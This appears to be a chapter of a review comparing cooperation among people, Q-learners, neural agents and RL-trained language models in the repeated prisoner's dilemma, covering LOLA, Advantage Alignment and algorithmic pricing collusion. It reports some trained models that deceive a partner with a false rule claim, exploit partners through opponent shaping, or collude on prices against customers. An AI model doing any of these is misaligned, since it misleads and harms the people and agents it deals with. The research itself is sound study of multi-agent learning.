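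The learners also need many rounds to reach high cooperation. Those that updated after every round took on the order of a million, and those that learned from batches took about 100,000. Barfuss and Meylahn think a well-known early study by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between Q-learners partly because its runs were too short.

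## People and Q-learners in the same games

A cooperation rate for Q-learners is hard to interpret without a human rate from the same game. Kasberger and colleagues provide both for twelve games. They combined the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, with R at 32, 40 or 48, with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. For each game they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners. They took the human data for eight games from earlier laboratory experiments. For the other four (R = 40 or 48 with δ = 0.9 or 0.95), they recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, who played up to 15 supergames each and changed partners within groups of ten.

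The algorithms in the main runs remember one round and have a learning rate η of 0.15. Their moves are completely random at first, and exploration then fades exponentially. Kasberger and colleagues measure how slowly it fades by the expected number of times a learner visits each entry in its table through random moves alone. This number is 20 in the main runs, so exploration drops to 1% after about 8,800 rounds. The same drop takes about 440,000 rounds in the high-exploration runs, where the number is 1,000.

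| R | δ | ΔRD | Basin of AllD | People | Q-learners, main runs | Q-learners, high exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | −0.32 | 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
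| 40 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

In the main runs, people cooperated more than Q-learners in every game, by 29 percentage points on average. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated 59.6% of the time and Q-learners 0.35%.

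The difference was statistically significant in eight of the twelve games. The other four all have a high δ, and in one of them people averaged 80% cooperation and the algorithms 39%. Most pairs of algorithms in that game ended up cooperating either almost always or almost never, so the 39% average is a poor guide to what any single pair will do. The standard deviation across pairs was 45 points, close to the maximum possible for that average. The human groups cooperated more than the pairs that defected but less than the pairs that cooperated fully, so a rank-based test shows no clear difference.

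### How well the human model predicts Q-learners

IRL-SG, which was fitted to human play and assumes that players learn only their opening move, also gives long-run predictions for six of these games. Kasberger and colleagues did not make this comparison, and its figures were produced in different ways. IRL-SG's simulated players changed partners within groups of 14 for 10,000 supergames. The people also changed partners, but they played a few dozen supergames at most, and their cooperation rates average over the whole session, including the early rounds. Each Q-learner kept one partner throughout and trained for at least 100 million rounds, and its cooperation was measured only after training.

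| R | δ | ΔRD | IRL-SG, median after 10,000 supergames | People | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | −0.32 | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.5 | −0.11 | 1% | 21% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 40% | 45% | 3% |
| 32 | 0.75 | −0.07 | 6% | 19% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 51% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 80% | 68% | 31% |

The easiest thing to predict is the direction in which cooperation changes. Kasberger and colleagues measured only the algorithms' final strategies, but all moves are random at first, so every pair starts at about 50% cooperation. In the three games with a negative ΔRD, the Q-learners fell to zero, as IRL-SG predicts. In the two games with a ΔRD between 0 and 0.15, IRL-SG predicts that cooperation stays near its starting level, but the Q-learners fell almost to zero. In the most favorable of the six games, it predicts a rise to 80%, but the Q-learners fell to 31%.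 IRL-SG therefore gets the direction right only in the three games where it predicts defection, whereas a forecast of decline in every game would have been right in all six.

People moved in the predicted direction in the four new human treatments, all of which have a ΔRD of at least 0.29. Cooperation rose from 68–73% in the first supergame to 86–99% in the last.

The next level of prediction is the ΔRD above which cooperation rises instead of falling. For people, this threshold is between 0 and about 0.15. In these six games, the Q-learners' cooperation never returns to its starting level, even at a ΔRD of 0.36. In the full set of twelve games, their cooperation exceeds 50% only in the three with the most favorable basin sizes, all of which have a δ of at least 0.9.

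IRL-SG's predicted cooperation rates differ from the actual rates by an average of 24 percentage points for Q-learners, compared with 11 for people. Predicting zero cooperation in every game would have given an average error of only 6 points for the Q-learners. The 11-point figure for people is not a fully independent test, because the human data include the New York sessions, which were also used to fit the model.

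### Why the risk-dominance margin is not enough

A model with parameters fitted to people might well get Q-learners' cooperation levels wrong. ΔRD has no fitted parameters, so it had a better chance of carrying over to Q-learners, and to some extent it does. Across their main settings, including runs with longer memory, Kasberger and colleagues estimate that a 0.1 increase in ΔRD is associated with about 7.6 percentage points more cooperation.

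But Q-learners can behave very differently in two games with nearly the same ΔRD. The game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 has a ΔRD of 0.14, and the game with R = 32 and δ = 0.95 has a ΔRD of 0.13. People cooperated 60% of the time in the first and 52% in the second, so ΔRD predicts their behavior reasonably well. Q-learners cooperated 0.35% of the time in the first and 38% in the second.

With more exploration, much of that 38% disappears, and the rates in the two games are 0% and 8%. But the problem then appears at a ΔRD of about 0.35, where Q-learners with high exploration cooperated 27% of the time when δ was 0.75 and 85% when δ was 0.95.

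The basin of attraction of AllD predicts the Q-learners' cooperation better than ΔRD does. The twelve games form 66 pairs, and in 8 of those pairs the Q-learners in the main runs cooperated less in the game with the higher ΔRD. Ranking the games by basin size produces only 3 such errors. For people, ΔRD does better, with 4 errors compared with 6 for basin size. These differences are small for twelve games, but there is a plausible reason why basin size works better for Q-learners. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 adds only 0.05 to ΔRD, but it doubles the total value of lasting cooperation, from 10 to 20 in rescaled payoffs, while the loss from cooperating alone in one round stays the same. A Q-learner compares such totals directly. Basin size also depends on them, and it falls by about half with the same change in δ.

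Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson studied the same question in a 2024 working paper, *Lab to algorithms: Predicting AIs with humans, and vice versa*. Their earlier paper with Weidman on human groups, *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, used the basin of AllD to measure how risky cooperation is. According to Kasberger and colleagues, the 2024 paper used Q-learners with two internal states and also found less cooperation where that basin was larger. It found more cooperation among algorithms that update only the action they took than among those that update every action, as in the earlier results on pricing.

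### A frontier built from the basin

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposes a measure designed for Q-learners. It is based on a large population in which a share p plays grim trigger, the rest play AllD, and the strategy that earns more spreads. Grim trigger spreads when p is above the basin size p*, and AllD spreads when p is below it. The basin size gives only this threshold. Schaefer also measures how strongly the population is pulled toward each end, by adding up the speed of change from p* to 1 and from p* to 0. He calls the two sums kinetic energies.

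The speed of change at p is p(1−p) times the difference in payoffs, and that difference is a straight line that crosses zero at p*. Working out the two sums gives the ratio

E_C/E_D = (1−p*)³(1+p*) / [p*³(2−p*)],

where E_C is the pull toward cooperation and E_D the pull toward defection. At p* = 1/2 the ratio is 1. In Schaefer's simulations, cooperative strategies begin to appear when

E_C/E_D ≈ [δ/(1−δ)] · K·ε,

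where ε is the exploration rate and K is a constant that he estimates separately for each learning rate. He argues that the ratio contains information that the basin leaves out. By the formula above, though, the ratio depends on the payoffs and δ only through p*, so what the criterion adds to the basin is the factor δ/(1−δ). Patient learners need a smaller basin before they cooperate.

The criterion correctly orders the two games with a ΔRD near 0.14. Ignoring the exploration term, the ratio is about 14 against a requirement of 3 in the game with δ = 0.75, and about 400 against a requirement of 19 in the game with δ = 0.95. The ratio is therefore about 5 times the requirement in the first game and 21 times in the second. For the high-exploration runs in the table of twelve games, ranking by this factor puts only one pair in the wrong order (the games at 27% and 20%), though the game with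 no cooperative equilibrium has to be left out. For the main runs, it puts 6 pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than ranking by the basin alone. This fits with how Schaefer built the criterion, since his learners explore at a constant rate.

Schaefer based the criterion on simulations of 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, and ran 100 games of a million rounds for each. He counted a pair's strategies as cooperative if the pair returned to cooperation after mutual defection and neither player could end up exploited more than half the time. This definition excludes two grim-trigger players but includes pairs that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When he included unforgiving strategies such as grim trigger, he found no comparably clear frontier.

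Schaefer then compared his Q-learners with people in 24 laboratory treatments, using the opening moves of each person's seventh supergame. The correlation between the two sets of cooperation rates was above 0.8 and stayed there as people gained experience. He concludes that people and Q-learners cooperate under similar conditions.

I would put less weight on this correlation than its size suggests.

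For each of the 24 human games, Schaefer averaged the 100 simulated cases closest to it in distance from the equilibrium threshold and distance past the frontier, instead of running the algorithms on the game itself. He also set the exploration term to zero for people. If cooperation rises with distance past the frontier for both people and algorithms, this procedure will produce a high correlation almost automatically.

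A high correlation also doesn't mean that people and Q-learners cooperate at similar rates. In the twelve games that Kasberger and colleagues studied, human and Q-learner cooperation rates have a correlation of 0.87, but people cooperate 29 percentage points more on average. In one game, people cooperate 60% of the time and Q-learners 0.35%. Schaefer's direct comparison of his measure with the basin rests on even less evidence, because the two differ on only one human treatment. People in that treatment cooperated less than half the time, as his measure implies, but he notes that one treatment can't settle the question.

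### Exploration, memory and changing partners

With more exploration, Q-learners' cooperation depends more on the game. In the high-exploration runs, cooperation fell in most of the games where it had been low or moderate and rose in the three most favorable ones. Q-learners cooperated more than people only at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48, and by just 2 and 4 percentage points.

The game with R = 32 and δ = 0.95 shows why cooperation can fall. A third of the learners ended with AllD in the main runs, and 92% did with high exploration. Kasberger and colleagues find this surprising because they consider win-stay-lose-shift an equilibrium in that game. But a player who defects against win-stay-lose-shift gains 18 points immediately and loses only 7 in the next round, so the strategy fails the condition δ > g. Learners that explore for longer have more chances to discover this gain.

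Extra exploration helps learners find win-stay-lose-shift in games where it is stable. In the four games with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9, its share rises steadily with exploration, and it becomes the most common strategy once learners can expect at least 100 random visits to each entry.

Kasberger and colleagues also ran a version in which exploration never dropped below 5% during training. Cooperation reached 92% in the most favorable game but only 0.4% at R = 32 and δ = 0.95. Exploration also faded much more slowly in these runs than in the main ones, so the two sets of runs differ in more than the 5% floor.

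Learners that never stop exploring don't settle on a strategy, so the useful measure is how much of their time they spend cooperating. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* compares win-stay-lose-shift with AllD by the gap between the values of the two actions under each strategy. Random fluctuations can reverse a small gap more easily than a large one, so learners should spend more time in the strategy with the larger gap. The boundary this predicts between cooperative and uncooperative games classifies simulated games with scores between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

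In the game where people and Q-learners differ most (R = 40, δ = 0.75), a rough calculation without exploration suggests that defection is much harder to dislodge than cooperation sustained by win-stay-lose-shift. Trying cooperation once against a partner who always defects (AllD) lowers a player's payoff by l, or 0.87. Trying defection once against a partner using win-stay-lose-shift lowers it by δ − g, or only 0.08. People in the same game don't depend on win-stay-lose-shift, and tit-for-tat and grim trigger punish a defector more heavily.

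Longer memory changes the results less than exploration does. Across all settings, a second round of memory raised cooperation by about one percentage point and a third round by even less. These averages combine some larger effects in opposite directions. With high exploration, learners with two rounds of memory cooperated at least 97% of the time in the three most favorable games, but only 3% of the time at R = 48 and δ = 0.75, where learners with one round of memory cooperated 27% of the time. Part of this may come from longer exploration. Kasberger and colleagues kept the expected number of random visits to each table entry constant, so learners with two rounds of memory, which have a larger table, explored for about four times as long.

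The learning rate mattered mainly when it was low. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, cooperation was about 16% with η = 0.05, against 39% in the main runs. Starting values mattered less than the proofs about optimistic learners might suggest, probably because the long initial random phase overwrites them. At R = 40 and δ = 0.95, cooperation ranged from 55% to 71% depending on the starting values, but at δ = 0.75 none of them raised it above 0.5%. Across all 75 combinations of memory, learning rate and exploration, people's average lead over the twelve games stayed between 20 and 50 points.

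The most obvious objection to the comparison is that people changed partners and the algorithms did not. Kasberger and colleagues first divided training into supergames but kept the same two learners together, which changed little. They then put learners in groups of ten and re-matched them at random after each supergame, as in their human sessions. This widened the gap between the algorithms and people, because the algorithms' cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48.

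One possible reason for the decline is that when the same two learners play every round together, their estimates tend to rise and fall together, and re-matching breaks that link. The groups of ten also trained for longer, since all ten learners had to settle. Kasberger and colleagues leave open how much of the decline the longer training explains.

### The strategies behind the rates

People and Q-learners also cooperate in different ways. In the four new human treatments, the tit-for-tat and grim-trigger families account for 83% to 95% of play. Q-learners with fixed partners almost never learn grim trigger. They sometimes learn tit-for-tat and more often learn win-stay-lose-shift. But when R = 48 and δ is at least 0.75, they most often cooperate through lose-shift (cooperating only after mutual defection), which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift.

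At R = 48, the share of learners using lose-shift rises from 56% to 64% as δ goes from 0.9 to 0.95. Two lose-shift players cooperate in half of their rounds, which helps explain why average cooperation falls from 66% to 60% even though future payoffs count for more. A 60% cooperation rate can therefore reflect very different behavior. Among people at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, it comes from a mix of conditional cooperators and defectors, while among these Q-learners it comes mostly from pairs that cooperate every other round.

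Lose-shift is not an equilibrium, because a player whose partner is about to cooperate would gain g by defecting, and both would return to mutual defection in either case. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that learners miss this because of outdated estimates. A learner may still associate exploiting its partner with the permanent mutual defection it experienced earlier in training. Cooperating every second round is worth 1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …, or 1/(1−δ²), while exploiting the partner once and then being stuck in defection would be worth 1 + g. The mistaken learner therefore prefers to cooperate when

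δ² > g/(1+g).

This is the equilibrium condition for grim trigger with δ² in place of δ. It requires δ to exceed 0.85 at R = 32, 0.63 at R = 40 and 0.28 at R = 48. Nine of the twelve games meet this condition, and lose-shift appeared in exactly those nine, although in two of them only 0.1% of learners used it. The mistake is also easy to make because the true gain from defecting can be small relative to the long-run value. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, the gain is 2 points on top of about 736.

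These strategies help explain why IRL-SG does badly on Q-learners. In the model, players nearly always cooperate after mutual cooperation and hardly ever after mutual defection. A lose-shift player does the reverse, and a win-stay-lose-shift player cooperates after both. Refitting the model's opening move to Q-learners would not fix this, because its fixed reactions to earlier rounds would still not match theirs.

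When the algorithms are re-matched in groups of ten, lose-shift disappears and grim trigger becomes their main cooperative strategy. Their reactions are then closer to those in IRL-SG, but their cooperation rates are further from human ones. Similar strategies are therefore not evidence of similar cooperation rates, or vice versa.

### Why pricing algorithms can look more collusive

Pricing experiments seem to contradict all this. Two sellers deciding whether to keep prices high face a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against their customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that Q-learners consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. After one seller undercut the other, prices fell temporarily, then gradually recovered. The result held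 with different numbers of sellers and with unequal costs or demand.

The twelve-game comparison had no human players, but Tobias Werner, who co-wrote it, later ran market experiments with people. Some played against other people and some against pricing algorithms that had already been trained. According to Kasberger and colleagues' summary, Werner found that algorithms can be more collusive than humans.

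Patience and fixed partners explain only part of the difference. Pricing studies usually set δ near 0.95 and keep the same algorithms together, and Q-learners cooperate most in the prisoner's dilemma under these conditions. With high exploration, they cooperate more than people do. But in the main runs, which use the learning and exploration settings that Calvano and colleagues focused on, Q-learners still cooperate about 27 points less than people at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48.

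The number of available actions probably matters too. A seller can choose from many prices, so two algorithms can collude partially, and any price above the competitive level counts as collusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can only cooperate or defect. More prices may also make collusion harder for people, who have to settle on a particular price as well as on whether to cooperate. With only two actions and a high δ, people cooperate more than 80% of the time at R = 40 and 48, which leaves algorithms little room to cooperate more. None of these experiments varies only the number of actions, so this explanation is a guess.

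Some economists doubt that the pricing algorithms were colluding in a meaningful sense. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that the pattern depends heavily on exploration fading away, and that the apparent punishments may be by-products of learning. The prisoner's dilemma results support their argument in some games but not others. At R = 32 and δ = 0.95, cooperation drops from 38% to 0.4% when learners explore for longer and never stop completely during training, but at R = 48 it rises from 60% to 92%.

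## Neural-network agents trained together

A Q-learner with one round of memory stores eight values, and each round of play changes one of them. A neural network instead calculates its action from its weights, which number in the thousands for a small network and in the billions for a language model. It uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that changes how it acts after one history of play also changes how it acts after others. A network that learns to defect after mutual defection may start defecting after mutual cooperation too.

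Many of these agents directly learn a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, without first estimating what the actions are worth. After a batch of games, a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the agent's own expected payoff. The calculation treats the partner as fixed, even though the partner is also learning.

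### The gradient in the one-shot dilemma

The simplest case is a policy with a single weight θ and no memory. The agent cooperates with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and its partner cooperates with probability q. In rescaled payoffs, the agent expects to earn

V = pq − p(1−q)·l + (1−p)q·(1+g).

The gradient is the rate at which V changes with θ:

dV/dθ = −p(1−p)·[qg + (1−q)l].

The bracket is the average payoff an agent loses by cooperating. The agent loses g if its partner cooperates and l if its partner defects. Both numbers are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so the gradient is negative for every p and q, and each step makes both agents less likely to cooperate.

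The factor p(1−p) affects only the speed. In the running example (g = 1, l = 0.5), with a learning rate η of 1, two agents that start at 99% cooperation take nearly 100 steps to fall to 90%. They take about 15 more to reach 50%, then about 20 more to reach 10%. A training curve can therefore look flat for a long time before cooperation collapses.

A real agent doesn't know q and has to estimate the gradient from the payoffs it receives. If it earns π, it changes θ by η·(π − b)·(1−p) after cooperating and by −η·(π − b)·p after defecting. The baseline b is usually an average of payoffs. It looks like the aspiration level in the Bush–Mosteller model, but it cancels out of the average change, which is

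η·p(1−p)·(average payoff from cooperating − average payoff from defecting).

Adding a constant to every payoff does not change the average direction of learning, unlike in most versions of experience-weighted attraction (EWA). The constant's effects cancel on average because the rarer action gets the larger step.

Apart from the factor p(1−p), this is also the average push in EWA when the foregone-payoff weight w is 1. A policy-gradient learner uses only the payoff from the action it takes, yet on average it learns as if it gave full weight to what the other action would have earned. Mutual cooperation can reinforce itself to some extent at people's w of about 0.5, but not at w = 1.

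### What memory changes

If agents remember the previous round, cooperating now can affect what the partner does next. Suppose the partner reacts only to the agent's last move, and let r be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. For an agent that cooperates with probability p in every round, the gradient points toward cooperation when

δ·r·[p(1+l) + (1−p)(1+g)] > qg + (1−q)l.

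The left side is the discounted value of the partner's extra cooperation in the next round, and the right side is again the immediate loss from cooperating. In the running example, with δ = 0.9 and both agents cooperating half the time, r has to exceed 0.48. People who have just cooperated react more strongly than that, with an r of 0.64 in IRL-SG, the model fitted to laboratory sessions.

An untrained network has an r near zero because nothing has yet trained it to respond differently to its partner's cooperation and defection. Its partner therefore learns to defect. The network gains nothing by learning to reciprocate, since defecting against a partner that doesn't react gives a higher payoff after every history. Much of the benefit of punishing a defection comes from what the partner later learns from it, and an independent learner's gradient doesn't include that effect.

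In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues tested this with agents that knew the exact gradient of their long-run payoff and could react to the previous round. They trained pairs of these agents from random starting points in an infinitely repeated game with discounting. At the end of 50 runs, the independent learners were mostly defecting and earned about −2 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. In the version of the game that *LOQA* (2024) gives for the same kind of research, mutual cooperation pays −1, a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3, so g and l are both 1.

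### Networks in richer games

In 1996, Sandholm and Crites trained pairs of Q-learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using both tables and neural networks and several exploration schedules. Later papers cite their work as the first evidence that small networks trained together tend toward constant defection, although Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that the defection was partly due to short runs.

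In most situations outside the laboratory, cooperating or defecting takes a sequence of actions rather than a single choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied games with this property in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They train some policies that count as cooperative and others that count as defecting, then measure the payoffs when each kind plays against itself and against the other. A game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma.

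In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. Firing earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey, and both earn a reward if they are close together when the prey is caught. Each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce and where a hit removed the other player for longer. When the firing rate changed during learning, it almost always rose.

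Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because they are better at learning difficult behaviors. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. The effect of network size on cooperation therefore depends on the game.

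This limits what the risk-dominance margin (ΔRD) can predict. Leibo and colleagues tabulated the payoffs of both games and found that each reduces to a prisoner's dilemma, yet the same change to the agents raised cooperation in one game and lowered it in the other. ΔRD depends only on g, l and δ, so it doesn't account for how hard it is to learn to cooperate. That hardly matters in a laboratory dilemma, where both actions are equally easy to choose.

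### Accounting for the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule, LOLA, that adds the missing effect to the gradient. A LOLA agent predicts the partner's next learning step and asks how its own policy would change that step. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' long-run payoffs, and θ₁ and θ₂ their weights. Agent 1 moves its weights in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η·(∂V₁/∂θ₂)·(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

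The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much agent 1 gains if agent 2's weights change, and the last factor is how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. (With many weights, these become vectors and a matrix.)

Without memory, the extra term has little effect. In the one-shot dilemma, it is proportional to l − g. When g = l = 1, it is zero, because agent 2 loses the same amount by cooperating whatever agent 1 does. If the agents remember earlier moves, agent 1 can make cooperation profitable for agent 2 by reciprocating. In the same 50-run experiment, pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. The results were similar but noisier when the agents estimated the gradients from sampled games.

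Another problem is that LOLA assumes its partner is an ordinary independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant", since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. The computation LOLA requires also grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for language models.

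### Reinforcement learning on language models

Language models start from pretrained weights rather than random ones. Their training text includes a great deal about fairness and reciprocity, and developers have already trained them to be helpful, so they might resist the pull toward defection.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the actions A and B in the prompt and did not mention the prisoner's dilemma. After each batch of games, a standard reinforcement-learning method made moves more likely if they had led to above-average payoffs for the agent that made them, with future payoffs discounted at δ = 0.9. The updates changed only a small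 set of added weights.

Every model at first earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then fell to that payoff during training, which is drift toward defection in the strict sense. The models also became greedy in two bargaining games. In one, agents honestly told each other how much they valued some coins and then demanded all of them anyway.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, got the same result with a smaller model and a different algorithm. They trained pairs of agents built on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on games of 20 rounds, in which each agent saw only the previous round. In every run, both agents ended with an average payoff of 1.00, the payoff for mutual defection.

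The condition on r suggests why the models' cooperative habits didn't protect them. It depends on how strongly a partner reacts, and a model that cooperates whatever happens gives its partner no reason to cooperate. Piche and colleagues found that a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was too trusting in this way when it used little reasoning. They kept it fixed and trained a 7-billion-parameter model against it in the coin game. The smaller model learned to claim that scissors beat rock, which, if true, would have entitled it to more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim.

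Developers rarely train models on social dilemmas, so the effects of ordinary training may matter more in practice. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven publicly released model families: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and copies of each played 200 rounds and could see up to the last 40.

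One of the games was a three-player version of the dilemma, in which a player cooperates by giving up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. The table shows average cooperation at the highest and lowest benefits tested.

| Training stage | Total benefit 2.4 times the cost | Total benefit 1.1 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| After example answers | 15.9% | 13.4% |
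| After preference or reward training | 11.7% | 8.7% |

Most of the fall comes from training on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. Some of the fall may reflect a better understanding of the game rather than a loss of cooperative values. The base models cooperate about half the time, whatever the benefit, as they would if they often picked more or less at random. In the other games with two equal options per player, Liu and colleagues found that trained models responded more to the payoffs on average than base models did. The figures also compare separate versions of a model, so they don't measure drift.

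### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper relative of LOLA, called Advantage Alignment, to language models. It uses each move's advantage, meaning how much better the rest of the game went for a player than in comparable games. Instead of agent 1's own advantage A₁(t) alone, the move in round t gets the credit

A₁(t) + κ·δ·A₂(t)·[δ·A₁(t−1) + δ²·A₁(t−2) + …],

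where A₂ is the partner's advantage and κ sets the strength of the extra term. If agent 1 has done well recently, the bracket is positive, and moves that help the partner get extra credit. If it has done badly, perhaps because the partner exploited it, moves that hurt the partner get extra credit. The formula therefore builds in something close to tit-for-tat.

With this term, Qwen 2.5 agents with 7 billion parameters averaged 2.96 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, which implies, given the payoffs, that they cooperated in 96–98% of moves. Without it they averaged 1.0, so they always defected. The agents trained with the term also stopped cooperating with a constant defector after losing the first round. In the coin game, Piche and colleagues trained a new, independent learner against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new learner also learned to cooperate, because cooperating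 had become the most profitable response.

The method is still fragile. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of eight runs was unstable, and in each bargaining game, two of eight ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, in the coin game, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which competing companies may not want to share.

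An agent that can influence its partner's learning won't necessarily use that influence to bring about cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of agents in which one updated its weights after every 20-round game, while the other, the shaping agent, updated only after five games and learned from its total payoff. The shaping agent cooperated at first, then gradually defected more while its partner kept cooperating. By the end, the shaping agent earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, although the partner could have earned more by always defecting. One possible reason the partner kept cooperating is the factor p(1−p), since an agent that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting and so learns little about it.

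A shaping agent's reward strongly affects what it teaches its partner. When Garcia Segura and colleagues made the shaping agent's reward highest for mutual cooperation, both agents learned to cooperate. Rewarding the shaping agent for the sum of both payoffs instead moved the equilibrium to one where it cooperates and its partner defects.

### Training with varied partners

Weis and colleagues got agents to cooperate without any special learning rule. The agents were recurrent networks with a 128-unit memory, and they played games with g = l = 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy that reacted to the previous round with randomly chosen probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

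Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs, with both learning algorithms tested. Without the fixed strategies, they ended in the mutual defection described earlier. They also ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues kept the fixed strategies but told the agents who their partner was, so a variety of partners isn't enough by itself to produce cooperation.

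Their explanation has three steps, which they tested separately. First, an agent that doesn't know its partner has to infer the partner's strategy from the early rounds and adapt during the game. Second, this makes the agent exploitable, because a partner can behave in ways that lead it to cooperate. A new agent trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to do this and took the larger share of the payoffs. Third, when two such exploiters train against each other, each pushes the other toward cooperation. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the partner has no adaptation to influence.

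The third step is the least secure. When trained with a standard policy-gradient method, some pairs of agents that started as exploiters moved toward cooperation but later collapsed into mutual defection.

Past versions of the same agent may not provide enough variety in opponents. Piche and colleagues had their language models play half their games against earlier versions of themselves, and without the Advantage Alignment term every run still ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of a model are probably much more alike than randomly chosen strategies, some of which punish defection.

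Even when agents learn to cooperate, they may do so only with the partner they trained with. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) found that some algorithms in simulated price competition learned to keep prices high with their training partner but were easily exploited by an opponent that had learned the best response to them. A high cooperation rate in self-play is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave with a new partner.

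### Sophisticated EWA and strategic teaching

Sophisticated EWA is the closest counterpart to a partner-shaping agent among models of human learning. In *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) divide players into adaptive players, who learn by ordinary EWA, and sophisticated players, who know that others learn this way, forecast what they will do next, and respond to the forecast.

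A sophisticated player scores action j by its expected payoff:

A_j = Σ_k [σ′·P_k(sophisticated) + (1−σ′)·P_k(adaptive)]·π(j,k).

Here π(j,k) is the payoff from playing j against k, and each P_k is the probability that a partner of that type plays k. The player expects a share σ′ of others to be sophisticated. This can differ from the true share, σ, so the model allows people to think they are unusually clever.

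Camerer and colleagues estimated what share of players are sophisticated and what share the sophisticated players believe are. They used a game in which people pick numbers and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. About a quarter of inexperienced players were sophisticated, and they behaved as if nobody else was. Among people who had played such games before, about three quarters were sophisticated, but those players still underestimated the share. These guessing-game figures may not apply to the prisoner's dilemma.

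Forecasting alone would not produce cooperation in the dilemma, because a player who looks only one round ahead defects whatever it expects its partner to do. Cooperation requires the model's second component, strategic teaching. A teacher picks the plan of future moves with the highest discounted total payoff, taking into account how each move will change an adaptive partner's attractions.

Teaching works only if the partner can learn about conditional strategies, or at least about how the teacher reacts, just as LOLA needs agents with memory. An adaptive partner who chooses between single actions can't always be taught. In the running example with w = 0.5, if the teacher always cooperates, the average push on a partner who cooperates with probability p is 4p − 3.5, which is positive only when p is above 87.5%. If the teacher defects, the push is always toward defection. So when p is below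 87.5%, no plan of the teacher's can raise cooperation.

Like a sophisticated player with σ′ = 0 in the human model, a LOLA agent treats its partner as an ordinary learner even when the partner is another LOLA agent. Inexperienced people made the same mistake in the guessing game.

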